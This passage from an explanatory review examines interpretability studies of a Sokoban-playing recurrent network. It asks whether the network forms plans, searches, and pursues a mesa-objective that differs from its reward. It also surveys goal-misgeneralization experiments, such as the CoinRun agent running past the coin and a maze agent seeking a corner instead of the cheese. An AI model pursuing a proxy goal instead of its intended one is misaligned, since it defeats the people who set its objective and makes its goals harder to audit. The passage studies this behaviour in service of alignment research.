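Much of that rise comes from allowing three attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently 49.3% of the time, at least one of three would succeed in 1 − 0.507³, or about 87%, of situations. The same calculation for agent direction gives about 20%, almost exactly the reported figure. The best case therefore overstates control, but the average understates it for boxes because it includes pushes that any competent agent should refuse. On either measure, editing the box plan has a large effect in difficult levels that were not designed for testing such edits.

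Differences between the two experiments may explain why the result for agent direction was weak when success rates in the handmade levels were above 90%. Bush and colleagues marked an entire route at every step and left the agent only one alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the agent's current square, so the rest of the memory still contained the old plan. Their agent probe also predicts the direction in which the agent will leave a square, which Bush and colleagues had found harder to read than the direction from which it arrives.

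The probe accounts for another part of the difference. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports edits made directly to the path channels. These are the parts of the memory whose activation at a square marks a planned move in a particular direction. Under a similar any-direction measure, the edits succeeded in 86.3% of cases for box movement and 53.2% for agent movement. The agent figure is lower because the agent's own path channels affect its actions only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test included steps when it was. Box routes therefore seem to take priority, with the agent's own path guiding it between pushes.

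The effect of an edit also depends on how good the new plan is. In a level with two equally good paths, Taufeeque and colleagues could commit the agent to either one with an edit at the first step. When they forced a worse plan on the agent and then stopped editing, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. The network evidently keeps revising its plan during play.

### Pacing to gain computing time

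If the plan matters and improves with computation, an agent should gain from delaying pushes that it can't undo. Taufeeque and colleagues found evidence of this in normal play. The agent sometimes walks in a small cycle and returns to where it started without touching a box. Each move incurs the step penalty and achieves nothing on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. They argue that training encourages the cycles because the extra steps give the network time to develop its plan.

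Waiting helps mainly by preventing early mistakes. On levels that the agent solved only with six thinking steps, it placed its first box about four steps too early without them. In one test, six thinking steps turned 6.87% of all levels from failures into successes, but turned 2.23% from successes into failures.

Several measurements connect the cycles with planning. On hard levels, the box plan had an F1 of about 51% when a cycle began, compared with 68% at matching times in other episodes. F1 rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them, while the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during cycles and 1.37 outside them. But a poor plan has more room to improve, so it might improve faster whether or not the agent was pacing to improve it.

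Replacing the cycles gives stronger evidence. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers also stopped the agent just before a cycle and made it wait for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps. This means the agent mostly needed the extra time rather than the movement.

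The original agent had no action for standing still, so it could gain time only by moving. Taufeeque and colleagues then trained new networks for 800 million steps with a waiting action, whose penalty they set at 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, while the penalty for every move stayed at 0.1. If the cycles were accidents, the agent shouldn't replace them with waiting when the waiting penalty is smaller. But if it was cycling to gain time, a smaller penalty should make it wait more, with about the same total delay because every delay was still penalized. The results fit the second explanation. The agent waited more often when the penalty was smaller, while the total number of steps spent waiting or cycling stayed roughly constant, falling slightly.

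This experiment shows that training favours the delay, and the measurements of the plan suggest its purpose. The experiment doesn't show that the network represents itself as stalling. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 of only 31.0%, against 12.8% for always answering yes. An unfinished plan might produce the back-and-forth movement by itself, and training would have done little to remove it as long as the extra time helped more than it hurt. Some cycles are probably accidental, since a quarter of the early ones remained after six thinking steps.

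### How firmly the first claim stands

Besides the probes, an experiment on the network's memory supports the case that the agent forms a plan and acts on it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* sorts the memory's 96 channels into 59 path channels and 37 others. The researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute those channels from the previous observation. The channels could still respond to the board but could no longer store a plan over time. Erasing the path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still cut the share by 41.3%.

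*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) provided a partial check of the original findings in October 2026. Du and Chung gave teams of AI agents the Sokoban environment and a trained network, and asked whether the network formed plans and how these guided its behaviour. The teams had no web access and did not receive the findings of Bush and colleagues, which Du and Chung had divided into 11 parts. Over three runs, the teams recovered an average of 8.33 parts, or 75.8%. They were better at finding readable concepts than at designing edits that changed the agent's behaviour.

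This isn't an independent replication, since Chung also co-wrote the original paper. The language models behind the teams may also have been trained on that paper. But memory probably doesn't fully explain the result, because other automated research systems using some of the same models recovered at most 19.2%. Du and Chung's result mainly supports the claim that a researcher who looks for planned moves in the network will find them, and adds less support for the claim that these moves drive behaviour.

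The evidence on behaviour is strong without it. Two groups trained their own networks and used different levels and different kinds of edit. Both could change where the agent pushed its boxes by changing the routes in its memory. The groups share one researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, so they aren't fully independent, but a flaw in one set of levels or one type of edit can't explain both results. The objection that extra ticks only extract more complex features from the board is now weak, because the features that improve with extra ticks include the boxes' future routes, and the agent acts on them.

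The first claim is close to settled for box routes in Sokoban, but it is less secure for a plan in the full sense of a sequence of future actions. A map of box routes doesn't specify which box the agent will move first or how it will walk from one box to the next, as Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge. Their probe for the next box to move reached an F1 of 74.2%, so the network contains information about the order. But edits based on that probe changed the agent's behaviour in only 5.5% of cases on average and 15.1% at best. The network may determine the order in some other way, or store it in a form that these edits don't change. Nobody has yet shown that the DRC holds a complete, ordered plan for a level and carries it out.

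## Deciding whether the planning is search or a set of local rules

The second claim, that the DRC finds its plan by search, is much less settled than the first, because the published findings conflict. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the network does not search. Bush and colleagues thought its planning strongly resembled parallel bidirectional search, which extends many routes at once, forward from the start and backward from the goal, until they meet. Four members of the 2024 team then examined the network's weights with other colleagues, and *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes learned counterparts of the main parts of a search algorithm. The published version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, no longer has "search" in its title.

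### What the earlier tests could detect

The 2024 finding rested mainly on two failed attempts to find signs of search. In the first, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan. They trained probes to predict the critic's output, the network's own estimate of future reward. Probes that read a whole layer explained at least 97.7% of the variance, while those that read one square at a time explained between 41.0% and 79.2%, depending on the layer. If the network valued each plan separately, the squares on a good route might show a different value from those on a bad one. The researchers checked for such a pattern by eye and found none. They suspect the whole-layer probes relied on an indirect count of the squares the agent would still step on, which almost determines the future reward because each step carries a penalty.

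In the second attempt, they compared the DRC with A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly expands the position with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. The estimate was the total distance from each box to its nearest target. The number of positions A* expanded on a level was only weakly related to the number of thinking steps the DRC needed to solve it.

Neither test would have detected the kind of search Bush and colleagues had in mind. A* expands positions one at a time, so its running time depends on how many alternatives it examines. The DRC updates every square at once, so a search inside it would take time proportional to the route's length. If two ends of a route each grow by one square per update, they close a gap of 14 squares in seven updates, however many dead ends the network explores. The 2024 results fit this pattern, since extra thinking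 helped more on levels with longer optimal solutions. The value probe tested only for the critic's estimate, but a network could compare routes by some other quantity.

Taufeeque and colleagues also reported no evidence that the network represents several plans at once. But their direction probes would have had trouble detecting multiple plans, because they assign each square a single label and so show only the stronger of two directions competing on that square.

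The evidence for search was also weak at this stage. Bush and colleagues showed one level in which the agent first planned an obvious but infeasible route, then changed to a longer one that worked. In another, the plan switched the leftmost box to a different target. These changes look like the agent evaluating its plans, but the examples were handpicked, and a probe can show that a plan changed without showing why.

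### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights. They inspected all 96 channels of the network's memory, sorted them into groups, and edited channels in four of the groups over 10,000 moves to see whether the agent would take a different action. The table gives the share of edits that succeeded.

| Channel group | Number of channels | What the channels mark | Successful edits |
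|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which the agent will push a box in a given direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares that the agent will leave in a given direction | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Planned moves in two or more directions | – |
| Grid next action | 4 | The agent's next move, at the agent's own square | 98.9% |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The agent's next move, at every square | 99.7% |
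| Entity | 8 | Targets, and in some channels boxes or the agent | – |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unknown | – |

Edits to the box and agent movement channels together succeeded in 88.1% of cases. The scores near 100% for the next-action channels are less informative than they look, because those channels are the last stage before the output and contain only the next move. The planning happens in the first three groups, the 59 path channels. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers erased what these channels had stored, which suggests that the network keeps most of its intermediate results there, whatever algorithm it runs.

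The algorithm works through kernels, which are small grids of weights that compute a square's new activation from its own and its neighbours' activations. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the following process:

1. **Starting segments.** The encoder activates path channels near the boxes, the targets and the agent. Around a box it marks squares that lie ahead in the channel's direction. Around a target it marks squares from which a box could arrive.
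2. **Extension.** Some kernels copy an activation to the next square in the same direction. Separate kernels do this forward from boxes and backward from targets. Others pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which adds a turn. The straight kernels have larger weights, so a route normally turns only when it can't continue straight.
3. **Stopping.** Extension alone would carry a route past its target or into a wall. The encoder and the channels that mark fixed features of the level add negative activation there, which cancels the overspill.
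4. **Pruning.** The extension kernels carry negative activation as well as positive. When a segment runs into an obstacle, negative activation spreads back along it and weakens it.
5. **Competition.** At each square, the channels for different directions suppress one another until one direction remains.
6. **Action.** Further kernels copy a box's route into the agent's channels, shifted by one square to where the agent has to stand to push. The agent's channels also extend a path from the agent to the box. The next-action channels then pick out the move at the agent's current square.

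After each move, the new observation cancels the part of the route that the agent has just carried out.

Competition creates a problem when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network handles this with short-term channels, which cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels, which cover moves from about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Only the short-term channels compete, so the network can store a later move without it interfering with the current one. Suppose one box must cross a square to the right and another must later cross it downwards. The long-term "down" channel holds the second push while the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel. Once the agent has pushed the first box across, the suppression ends and the downward push moves into the short-term channel.

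### A level with two equally good routes

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. The network makes three ticks per move, so its first eight ticks cover the first two moves and most of the third:

- **Tick 2.** Parts of both routes are already visible, because the encoder has marked the squares around the box and the target. On the box's own square, the channels for "down" and "right" are about equally active.
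- **Ticks 2 to 6.** The extension kernels lengthen both routes, forward from the box and backward from the target, and the turn kernels add the corners. On the box's square, "down" gains a lead.
- **Tick 6.** "Down" has won on the box's square.
- **Ticks 6 to 8.** Extension continues until tick 8, and the route that starts with "right" fades.

For about four ticks, the network represents two competing routes for the same box, then drops one. The 2024 analysis had found no sign of either behavior. The network also settles on the first push while it is still extending routes, whereas a textbook search finishes comparing routes before it chooses one.

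A simplified calculation shows how a tiny lead can decide the outcome. By the end of training, the weight with which a direction reinforces itself averages about 0.5, and the weight with which it affects the other directions averages about −0.2. If only two directions compete and nothing else contributes, each update gives

*d*′ = 0.5*d* − 0.2*r*

*r*′ = 0.5*r* − 0.2*d*

where *d* and *r* are the activations for "down" and "right". The sum *d* + *r* shrinks to 0.3 of its size at each update, but the gap *d* − *r* shrinks only to 0.7. The gap therefore grows by a factor of 7/3 relative to the sum. If the activations start at 0.51 and 0.49, "right" falls below zero on the fifth update. In the real network, signals from the board keep the winner from fading too, and non-linear functions limit how far activations can go.

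The network chooses "down" in a tie because that channel reinforces itself slightly more than the "right" channel does. When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence that the suppression determines which route is chosen, at least in this level. Most of the other networks they trained show the same mutual suppression.

### Backing out of a dead end

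Both routes in that level worked, so the network never had to abandon a bad one. To study a case where it did, Taufeeque and colleagues used a 20×20 level with misleading branches. The segment growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could continue up or turn. It continued up because the straight kernels have larger weights, then hit a wall, turned, and ran into a second wall.

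The second wall produced strong negative activation, which spread back along the segment and weakened the direction that had been dominant at the junction. The suppressed alternative then became active, and the segment grew along the new branch until it met the segment coming from the box. The correct route was visible twelve ticks, or four moves, after the collision. When the researchers forced the activations near that wall to be positive, the network kept the bad branch and planned a route through the wall.

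The researchers also tested pruning outside this one level. In 512 levels, they collected cases in which a planned move lost more than half its activation in one step after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term channels. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activation in short-term channels, such as competition between directions and avoiding moves that would leave a box stuck. The results show that negative neighbours often cause the loss when the two occur together, but the test did not measure how often the network prunes routes in ordinary play.

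This behaviour resembles depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then returns to the last junction. It also resembles the method in *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, but those mazes had only one possible route, while the DRC can hold two workable routes and drop one.

### Comparing the mechanism with a search algorithm

According to Taufeeque and colleagues, a search algorithm needs a representation of states, a transition model that determines which states an action can lead to, a heuristic that determines which states to explore next, and a value function that determines which plan to choose. The DRC has a counterpart to each, but none matches exactly.

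| Part of a search algorithm | Counterpart in the DRC | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| States | Directions marked on the squares of the board | The network treats each box separately and has no unified representation of a future board. |
| Transition model | Extension kernels and stopping signals | The kernels cover the movement of one box or the agent, and other signals have to cancel impossible moves. |
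| Heuristic | A preference for straight lines, and for nearby boxes and targets | All routes grow at once, so the network doesn't pick one position to expand next. |
| Value function | The strength of activations along a route | Strength doesn't measure the length of a route, and directions compete square by square. |

The most important difference is probably in the states. A standard Sokoban solver searches through positions of the whole board. An 8×8 area without inner walls has 635,376 possible arrangements of four boxes, or about 38 million including the player's position. A map of one direction per square is far smaller, with 64 squares and four directions. The DRC's long-term channels add some information about timing, but such a simplified map still makes it hard to represent how moving one box changes the options for another.

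The value function is the most disputed part. A* gives each complete plan a definite numerical score and compares plans by it. In the DRC, activation flows in both directions along a route until it settles, and each layer has its own version. The final choice is local, between at most four directions on a square, but the activations on the box's square also depend on what lies further along the route. The dead-end experiment showed that a distant wall can change which way the agent first pushes the box.

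Taufeeque and colleagues call the network's activations analogous to a value function. The analogy is weakest where search must estimate how good a plan's outcome would be. In one constructed case, the network chose the longer of two routes because that route's activation was stronger when it reached the target. The activations seem to measure how well a route connects, which is related to, but different from, how good the route is.

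### The case for local rules

A sceptic can accept this account and still deny that the network searches. The mechanism consists of fixed rules that the network applies at every square: continue straight, turn if blocked, cancel at walls, suppress weaker directions. These rules don't require the network to represent a finished solution, predict the resulting board or score it. Many small updates produce a route, and what looks like evaluation of that route could be a by-product of how activation spreads.

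The rules also have biases that a general evaluation of plans wouldn't produce. A preference for "down" over "right" is harmless in a tie, since any algorithm has to break ties somehow. But Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly reshaping an obstacle, sometimes changes the plan for reasons unrelated to which plan is better. The attraction towards boxes and targets works only when they are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. The researchers can't yet explain these behaviours, and they suspect that some of the 21 unlabelled channels contain further heuristics.

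Large levels provide the strongest evidence for this reading. The DRC's output head accepts only 10×10 boards, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with small probes that read the next action from the last recurrent layer. They built zigzag levels, in which the agent must move boxes through a series of vertical lanes. The network solved these levels up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16 and above, no matter how many thinking steps it had. The levels are long but straightforward, so the failure was not due to having too many alternatives to consider. A search algorithm with enough time and memory would have solved them.

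The new output agreed with the original head on only 77.9% of moves in medium levels. However, the plan itself also breaks down on large boards. In a 40×40 version of the dead-end level, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations faded as the route grew and couldn't extend it beyond 10 to 15 squares. When they multiplied the weights that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25×25 and dead-end levels up to 40×40, compared with 20×20 before. With a factor of 1.4 on the 40×40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop, the network could no longer backtrack, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

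A toy model in which each square passes on 80% of the activation it receives reproduces this pattern. After 15 squares, 0.8¹⁵, or about 4%, remains. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96%, which leaves about 20% even after 40 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the activation grows with every square and bad routes become hard to suppress. The 80% is an assumption and the real network is more complicated, but the example shows why the range of a plan could depend on the strength of a signal that training tuned for small boards.

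The network also fails on a small level modelled on Sussman's anomaly, a classic problem in which a planner can't reach two goals by handling them separately. It keeps trying to put two boxes onto the same target, which Taufeeque and colleagues describe as a trivial failure mode. A system that compared the outcomes of whole plans should rule this out, since only one box fits on a target, but a system that works out each box's route separately could easily do it.

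### Practical search also depends on heuristics

One reply is that finding heuristics in the DRC doesn't show that it isn't searching, because every practical search algorithm uses heuristics. A* relies on an estimate of the remaining distance. The chess program Stockfish uses rules to decide which moves to examine first and which to skip, and AlphaZero uses a trained network for a similar purpose. Limited depth doesn't rule out search either, since a chess engine can miss a winning plan that lies beyond the moves it has time to examine.

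Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 definition of search supports the reply. It allows for heuristics, partial plans and incomplete models of the environment, and its key feature is that competing plans are explicitly represented and one is selected. The agent does both in the level with two equally good routes, although only for one box and for a few ticks.

Local rules can also carry out an exact search. To find the shortest route through a maze, a program can write 0 on the goal, then repeatedly number each blank free square next to a numbered one, making it one higher than its lowest-numbered neighbour. An agent that always steps to a lower number will reach the goal by a shortest route. Each step uses only neighbouring squares, yet the method is a form of breadth-first search. The DRC's use of fixed rules on neighbouring squares is therefore compatible with its planning being either search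 or a set of local rules.

The reply is weaker against a narrower objection about how the parts fit together. In A* or Stockfish, the procedure that generates plans is separate from the function that scores them. A programmer can replace the scoring function, and the same procedure will search for plans that score well under the new one. Taufeeque and colleagues describe no such separation in the DRC. The same activations represent a route and determine whether the network keeps it, and the same kernels extend and prune routes. This is why, in the 1.4 experiment, strengthening the weights that extend routes also disrupted the network's ability to abandon bad ones.

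The evidence favours a mixed answer. The DRC carries out a limited search for single-box routes. It builds alternative routes, lets distant obstacles affect their strength and keeps one. The search has a short range, and the criterion for choosing a route is built into the weights. The evidence that the DRC searches over solutions to the whole level is much weaker. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which shortens its walk, but Taufeeque and colleagues say their account doesn't explain how it switches between boxes. When Bush and colleagues saw a box change targets, the network may have been comparing ways to pair boxes with targets, or the route to the first target may have lost strength.

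The low-confidence finding of 2024 is therefore too strong about single routes, but it may still be right about complete plans. Whether the DRC searches depends on the definition of search. It doesn't if search requires predicting a future state of the whole board and scoring it, but it does if partial plans only have to compete, with selection depending on where they lead. Further work on the existing levels can't settle which definition to use, although it could show whether the network ever compares complete solutions.

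### What the dispute changes about risk

Whether the planning is search or a set of local rules determines whether the DRC counts as a mesa-optimizer, but this affects the estimate of risk less than the label suggests. In the earlier illustration with five claims, confirming the first put the chance that all five are true at about 41%. Confirming the second as well would raise it only to 0.8³, or about 51%. The limited search found so far justifies a smaller increase, because the argument about mesa-optimizers concerns systems that can look for good outcomes in general.

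The dispute matters more for predicting what such a system could do in new conditions. A general search procedure can find longer and better plans when it gets more time. If its objective were wrong, more time would also make it better at pursuing that objective. The DRC's planning ability has a ceiling, and extra thinking didn't raise it on the zigzag levels. A developer who knew a system planned this way could expect its competence to break down outside a certain range, although the weight-scaling experiment shows that a small change to the weights can extend that range considerably.

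Whether the planning is search or a set of local rules also affects how researchers might inspect a system's goals. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that, if agents built on large language models search internally, researchers will be able to find, audit and correct the agents' goals. This would be easiest if a system stored its objective in one place and a separate procedure used it. If the objective is spread across rules for extending, stopping and suppressing routes, researchers may understand every rule and still have no single component to check or replace.

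Whether the planning is search or a set of local rules doesn't affect the evidence that the plan drives the agent's behaviour, because the edits to path channels work either way. Settling the question also wouldn't show whether the agent pursues the intended goal. A DRC could learn to start its backward routes from the wrong kind of square, much as the maze agent learned to seek red objects. It could then push boxes there competently whether it compared many complete plans or only extended each route by local rules.

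## Finding out what the agent is optimizing for

The third claim is that the agent evaluates its plans by its own objective, and the fourth is that this objective can differ from the reward while the agent remains competent. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, from FAR.AI, makes the strongest published statement on both. It answers "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The word "agentic" distinguishes the DRC from the transformers that other researchers had already called mesa-optimizers, which seem to fit a regression internally while making predictions.

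The team bases its answer on the DRC's planning process and learned value function, which they say differs in benign ways from what the training reward would call for. If they are right, they have found a mesa-objective inside an agent, and it doesn't match the base objective.

### A value function that ignores the length of a route

The team compares the activations in the path channels to a Q function, which estimates the future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. A strong "right" activation on a box's square favours pushing the box right. Targets further along the route strengthen this activation, and obstacles there weaken it.

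A true Q function would also give longer routes a lower value. Suppose one box remains, so placing it earns 1 for the box and 10 for the level. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, and ignoring any walking between pushes, a route of seven pushes is worth 11 − 0.7 = 10.3 and a route of thirteen is worth 9.7. Discounting widens the gap. Bush and colleagues trained their agent with a discount rate of 0.97, so a reward loses 3% of its value for each step of delay. The 11 points shrink to about 8.9 after seven steps and 7.4 after thirteen. Guez and colleagues ended every episode after 120 steps, which also favors shorter routes.

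According to the FAR.AI team, the activations that select a route don't capture its length. The agent still usually takes short routes because of how the network builds them. Each convolution extends a route by about one square, so the two ends of a short route tend to meet before those of a longer one. The connected route then becomes strong enough to suppress the alternatives. The preference for short routes therefore comes from timing, and the network doesn't need to calculate each route's length.

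Another part of the network does seem to track the number of remaining steps. The team thinks the critic probably counts the active squares in the path channels. But the critic's estimate doesn't select the agent's moves.

### Making the agent take the longer route

To test this explanation, the researchers built a level in which a box could reach its target by a left-hand route of 13 squares or a right-hand route of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's starting memory, leaving each two squares short of the target. The network extended both routes to the target, but the left one had stronger activation when it got there. The network then suppressed the right one, and the agent took the longer route.

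The researchers then changed the starting memory so that the left route was three squares short of the target and the right route two. This time the network chose the right route. The researchers concluded that the network's "true value" in this case is to pick the valid plan that is closer to the target, and that this normally looks like a preference for shorter plans.

The first result is good evidence that total length doesn't decide between routes, since otherwise the agent would have chosen the right-hand route. The evidence that closeness to completion decides is weaker. In the first test the routes were equally close to completion, so something else must have decided between them. In the second, the right-hand route was both closer to completion and shorter overall, so a simple preference for short routes predicts the same result. A better test would leave the longer route two squares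 from completion and the shorter route three, but the paper doesn't report one. It also doesn't report a test on a mirror image of the level, which would help check for a directional bias, since the network's weights treat the four directions slightly differently.

### A different goal or an imperfect method

The DRC may have its own objective of connecting boxes to targets as soon as possible. Alternatively, it may be pursuing short solutions, as the reward encourages, with a method that takes little compute and usually finds them.

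Breadth-first search has the same property. It explores outwards one step at a time, so shorter routes reach the goal earlier and it doesn't need to compare the lengths of complete routes. If someone altered its memory so that it had already explored most of a long route, it could return that route instead of a shorter one. It would be more natural to conclude that the method relies on starting from a blank memory than that the program had a different goal.

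The longer-route experiment can be interpreted the same way. The researchers put the network in a state it might never reach in normal play, where its usual method gave a worse answer. This is valuable evidence about where the preference for short routes comes from, but it doesn't show that the network has a different goal.

A mesa-optimizer must, by definition, represent its objective explicitly. The DRC represents the positions of targets and how strongly a route connects to them. Its behaviour also reflects route cost, but it doesn't seem to represent that cost explicitly when it selects a route. The mismatch with the reward may therefore be a sign that part of the objective isn't represented at all, which would weaken the case for calling the DRC a mesa-optimizer.

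The two interpretations would make different predictions if the timing favoured longer routes in ordinary levels. This could happen because the kernels that extend a route in a straight line are stronger than those that add turns, so the agent might choose a long, straight route over a shorter one with many turns. If it regularly did so from a blank memory, "complete the strongest connection" would predict its behaviour better than the reward does. The boxes would still reach their targets, and the agent would lose only a few tenths of a point.

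### Experiments that could identify the goal

A high score doesn't show which goal an agent is optimizing for, because different goals often lead to the same moves. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this argument in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They compare the true goal with a proxy goal that leads to similar behaviour in most training levels. A level distinguishes the two goals if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does sufficiently badly on the true goal.

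Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the goals, and suppose that the proxy does no harm in the rest. Scale the total reward in each level to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy then loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is at most α. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best possible average, it can end with the proxy-seeking policy whenever

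α ≤ ε.

Bush and colleagues trained a Sokoban agent that solved 97.3% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty. A wrong goal that made it fail in 2% of levels could therefore be hidden among its ordinary failures. A wrong goal that only made it lose a few points would be even harder to notice. If the agent lost 0.6 points in half of all levels, its average score would fall by only 0.3 points, compared with the 14 points a solved level earns before step penalties.

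Researchers could look for levels in which plausible goals recommend different moves. The table gives some possibilities.

| Candidate goal | Why it fits ordinary levels | A level that would separate it from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Connect each box to a target as soon as possible | Short routes usually connect first. | A short route with many turns competes with a longer, straighter one. |
| Push each box to its nearest target | The nearest target is often a suitable one. | One box's nearest target is the only one that another box can reach. |
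| Never push a box off a target | Many levels don't require it. | A box must leave its target briefly to let another box pass. |

A failure is evidence of a different goal only if the agent acts competently while failing. In the small level where the DRC keeps trying to put two boxes on one target, its behavior serves no sensible goal, so this looks like a failure of planning. A better candidate for having a different goal would be an agent that skilfully put three boxes on targets and then would not move any of them, even though briefly moving one would let it finish the level.

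Researchers could also edit the goal and leave the planning intact. They could erase a target from the channels that mark targets and write it onto an empty square. They would also have to block the encoder's direct signals from the visible target to the path channels. If the agent then pushed a box to the empty square, they would have found how the network represents the target's location. However, the agent already adapts to new target locations in every level, so this result wouldn't reveal much about its objective. A more informative edit would make the agent keep boxes away from targets, or value one target above the others, while still planning competent routes.

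No published work on Sokoban agents up to October 2026 appears to include either kind of experiment. Du and Chung asked their AI agents about plans and how plans guide behaviour, and the findings they checked don't concern the agent's goal. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) uses rewards and probes for planned movements to compare Sokoban agents with and without memory between steps. Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI treat the question as unfinished, and their slides list reliably identifying a network's "true goal" as a research objective.

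### Agents that competently pursued the wrong goal

Researchers had already produced clear examples of agents learning the wrong goals in other games, though they didn't check whether the agents planned. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents in CoinRun, a platform game in which the player avoids obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles. The coin did have some influence, because the agent collected it somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by accident.

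The researchers found similar results in three other tests:

- **Cheese in a maze.** An agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- **Colour and shape.** An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials.
- **Keys and chests.** An agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, though half of them were useless.

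To separate a wrong goal from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues ask whether an agent's path τ is more probable under a mixture of reward-seeking agents than under a mixture of arbitrary policies, which they call devices:

*p*(τ | agents) > *p*(τ | devices).

If this holds on average but the agent earns little of the intended reward, the agent shows goal misgeneralization. The test uses only behaviour, and several goals may fit the same path. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been seeking the wall at the end of the level. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it continued through it to the right. However, the critic, which estimated reward, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different proxy from the part of the system that selected actions. This is a reason to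 be cautious about treating any value-like quantity in the DRC as the agent's goal.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. By their definition, a system's goal misgeneralizes when the system is capable of the intended task in a new setting but behaves consistently with another goal. The system doesn't have to represent either goal internally. In one example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and scored far worse than random behaviour, even though it could observe the penalties. In another, the researchers gave the language model Gopher ten examples of solving expressions with two unknowns. The model then asked questions such as "What's 6?" when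 an expression contained no unknowns.

These results are strong evidence for part of the fourth claim, that a trained system can keep its skills and direct them at the wrong goal. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers designed many of the examples to produce it. They also don't demonstrate mesa-optimization, as Langosco and colleagues state about their own work. Shah and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization can occur without explicit search, and a habit of moving right is enough to explain the CoinRun result. A system could also search internally for exactly the intended objective. Finding a planner in Sokoban and a wrong goal in CoinRun therefore doesn't establish that the two occur together.

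If an agent that plans also had a wrong goal, planning could make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a model of its environment and a biased model of reward. Improving the environment model makes the policy better at pursuing the wrong goal. In the DRC, strengthening the weights that extend routes let the agent solve larger levels. If the network had learned to send boxes to the wrong squares, the same change might have let it do so over longer distances.

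Later work has concentrated on prevention. Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin randomly in only 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour. *CoinRun* (2023) reports correct generalization from an agent that kept learning in the test levels without any reward information there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training in which an adversary selects levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the true goal then meets more and more levels that expose the error. They prove that an idealized version of this training prevents goal misgeneralization across the available levels, assuming that training can include levels that distinguish the true goal from a proxy and that the reward is reliable in them. In their grid-world experiments, current methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary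 random training but still sometimes failed.

Sokoban training already varies the positions of boxes, targets and walls, so an agent can't succeed by always going to one corner. The CoinRun experiments suggest that this variety should prevent the most obvious wrong goals. The DRC's apparent lack of a harmful goal is therefore weak evidence about planners trained on tasks with more misleading regularities. A direct test would be to train a DRC on levels where every target has the same colour and shape, then test it on levels where that colour and shape appear on different objects, as in the maze with the gem and the line.

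### Editing a goal in a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals inside an agent that showed goal misgeneralization. The agent is a network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which Langosco's team had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5×5 squares.

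When the cheese was not in the top right of the maze, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the two. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be that accurate. A simple statistical model using three distances raised the accuracy to 82.4%. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for the length of the path to it. If the agent were planning by comparing routes, its choice should depend on path length, so this looks more like a response to nearby cheese than a calculation of the best route.

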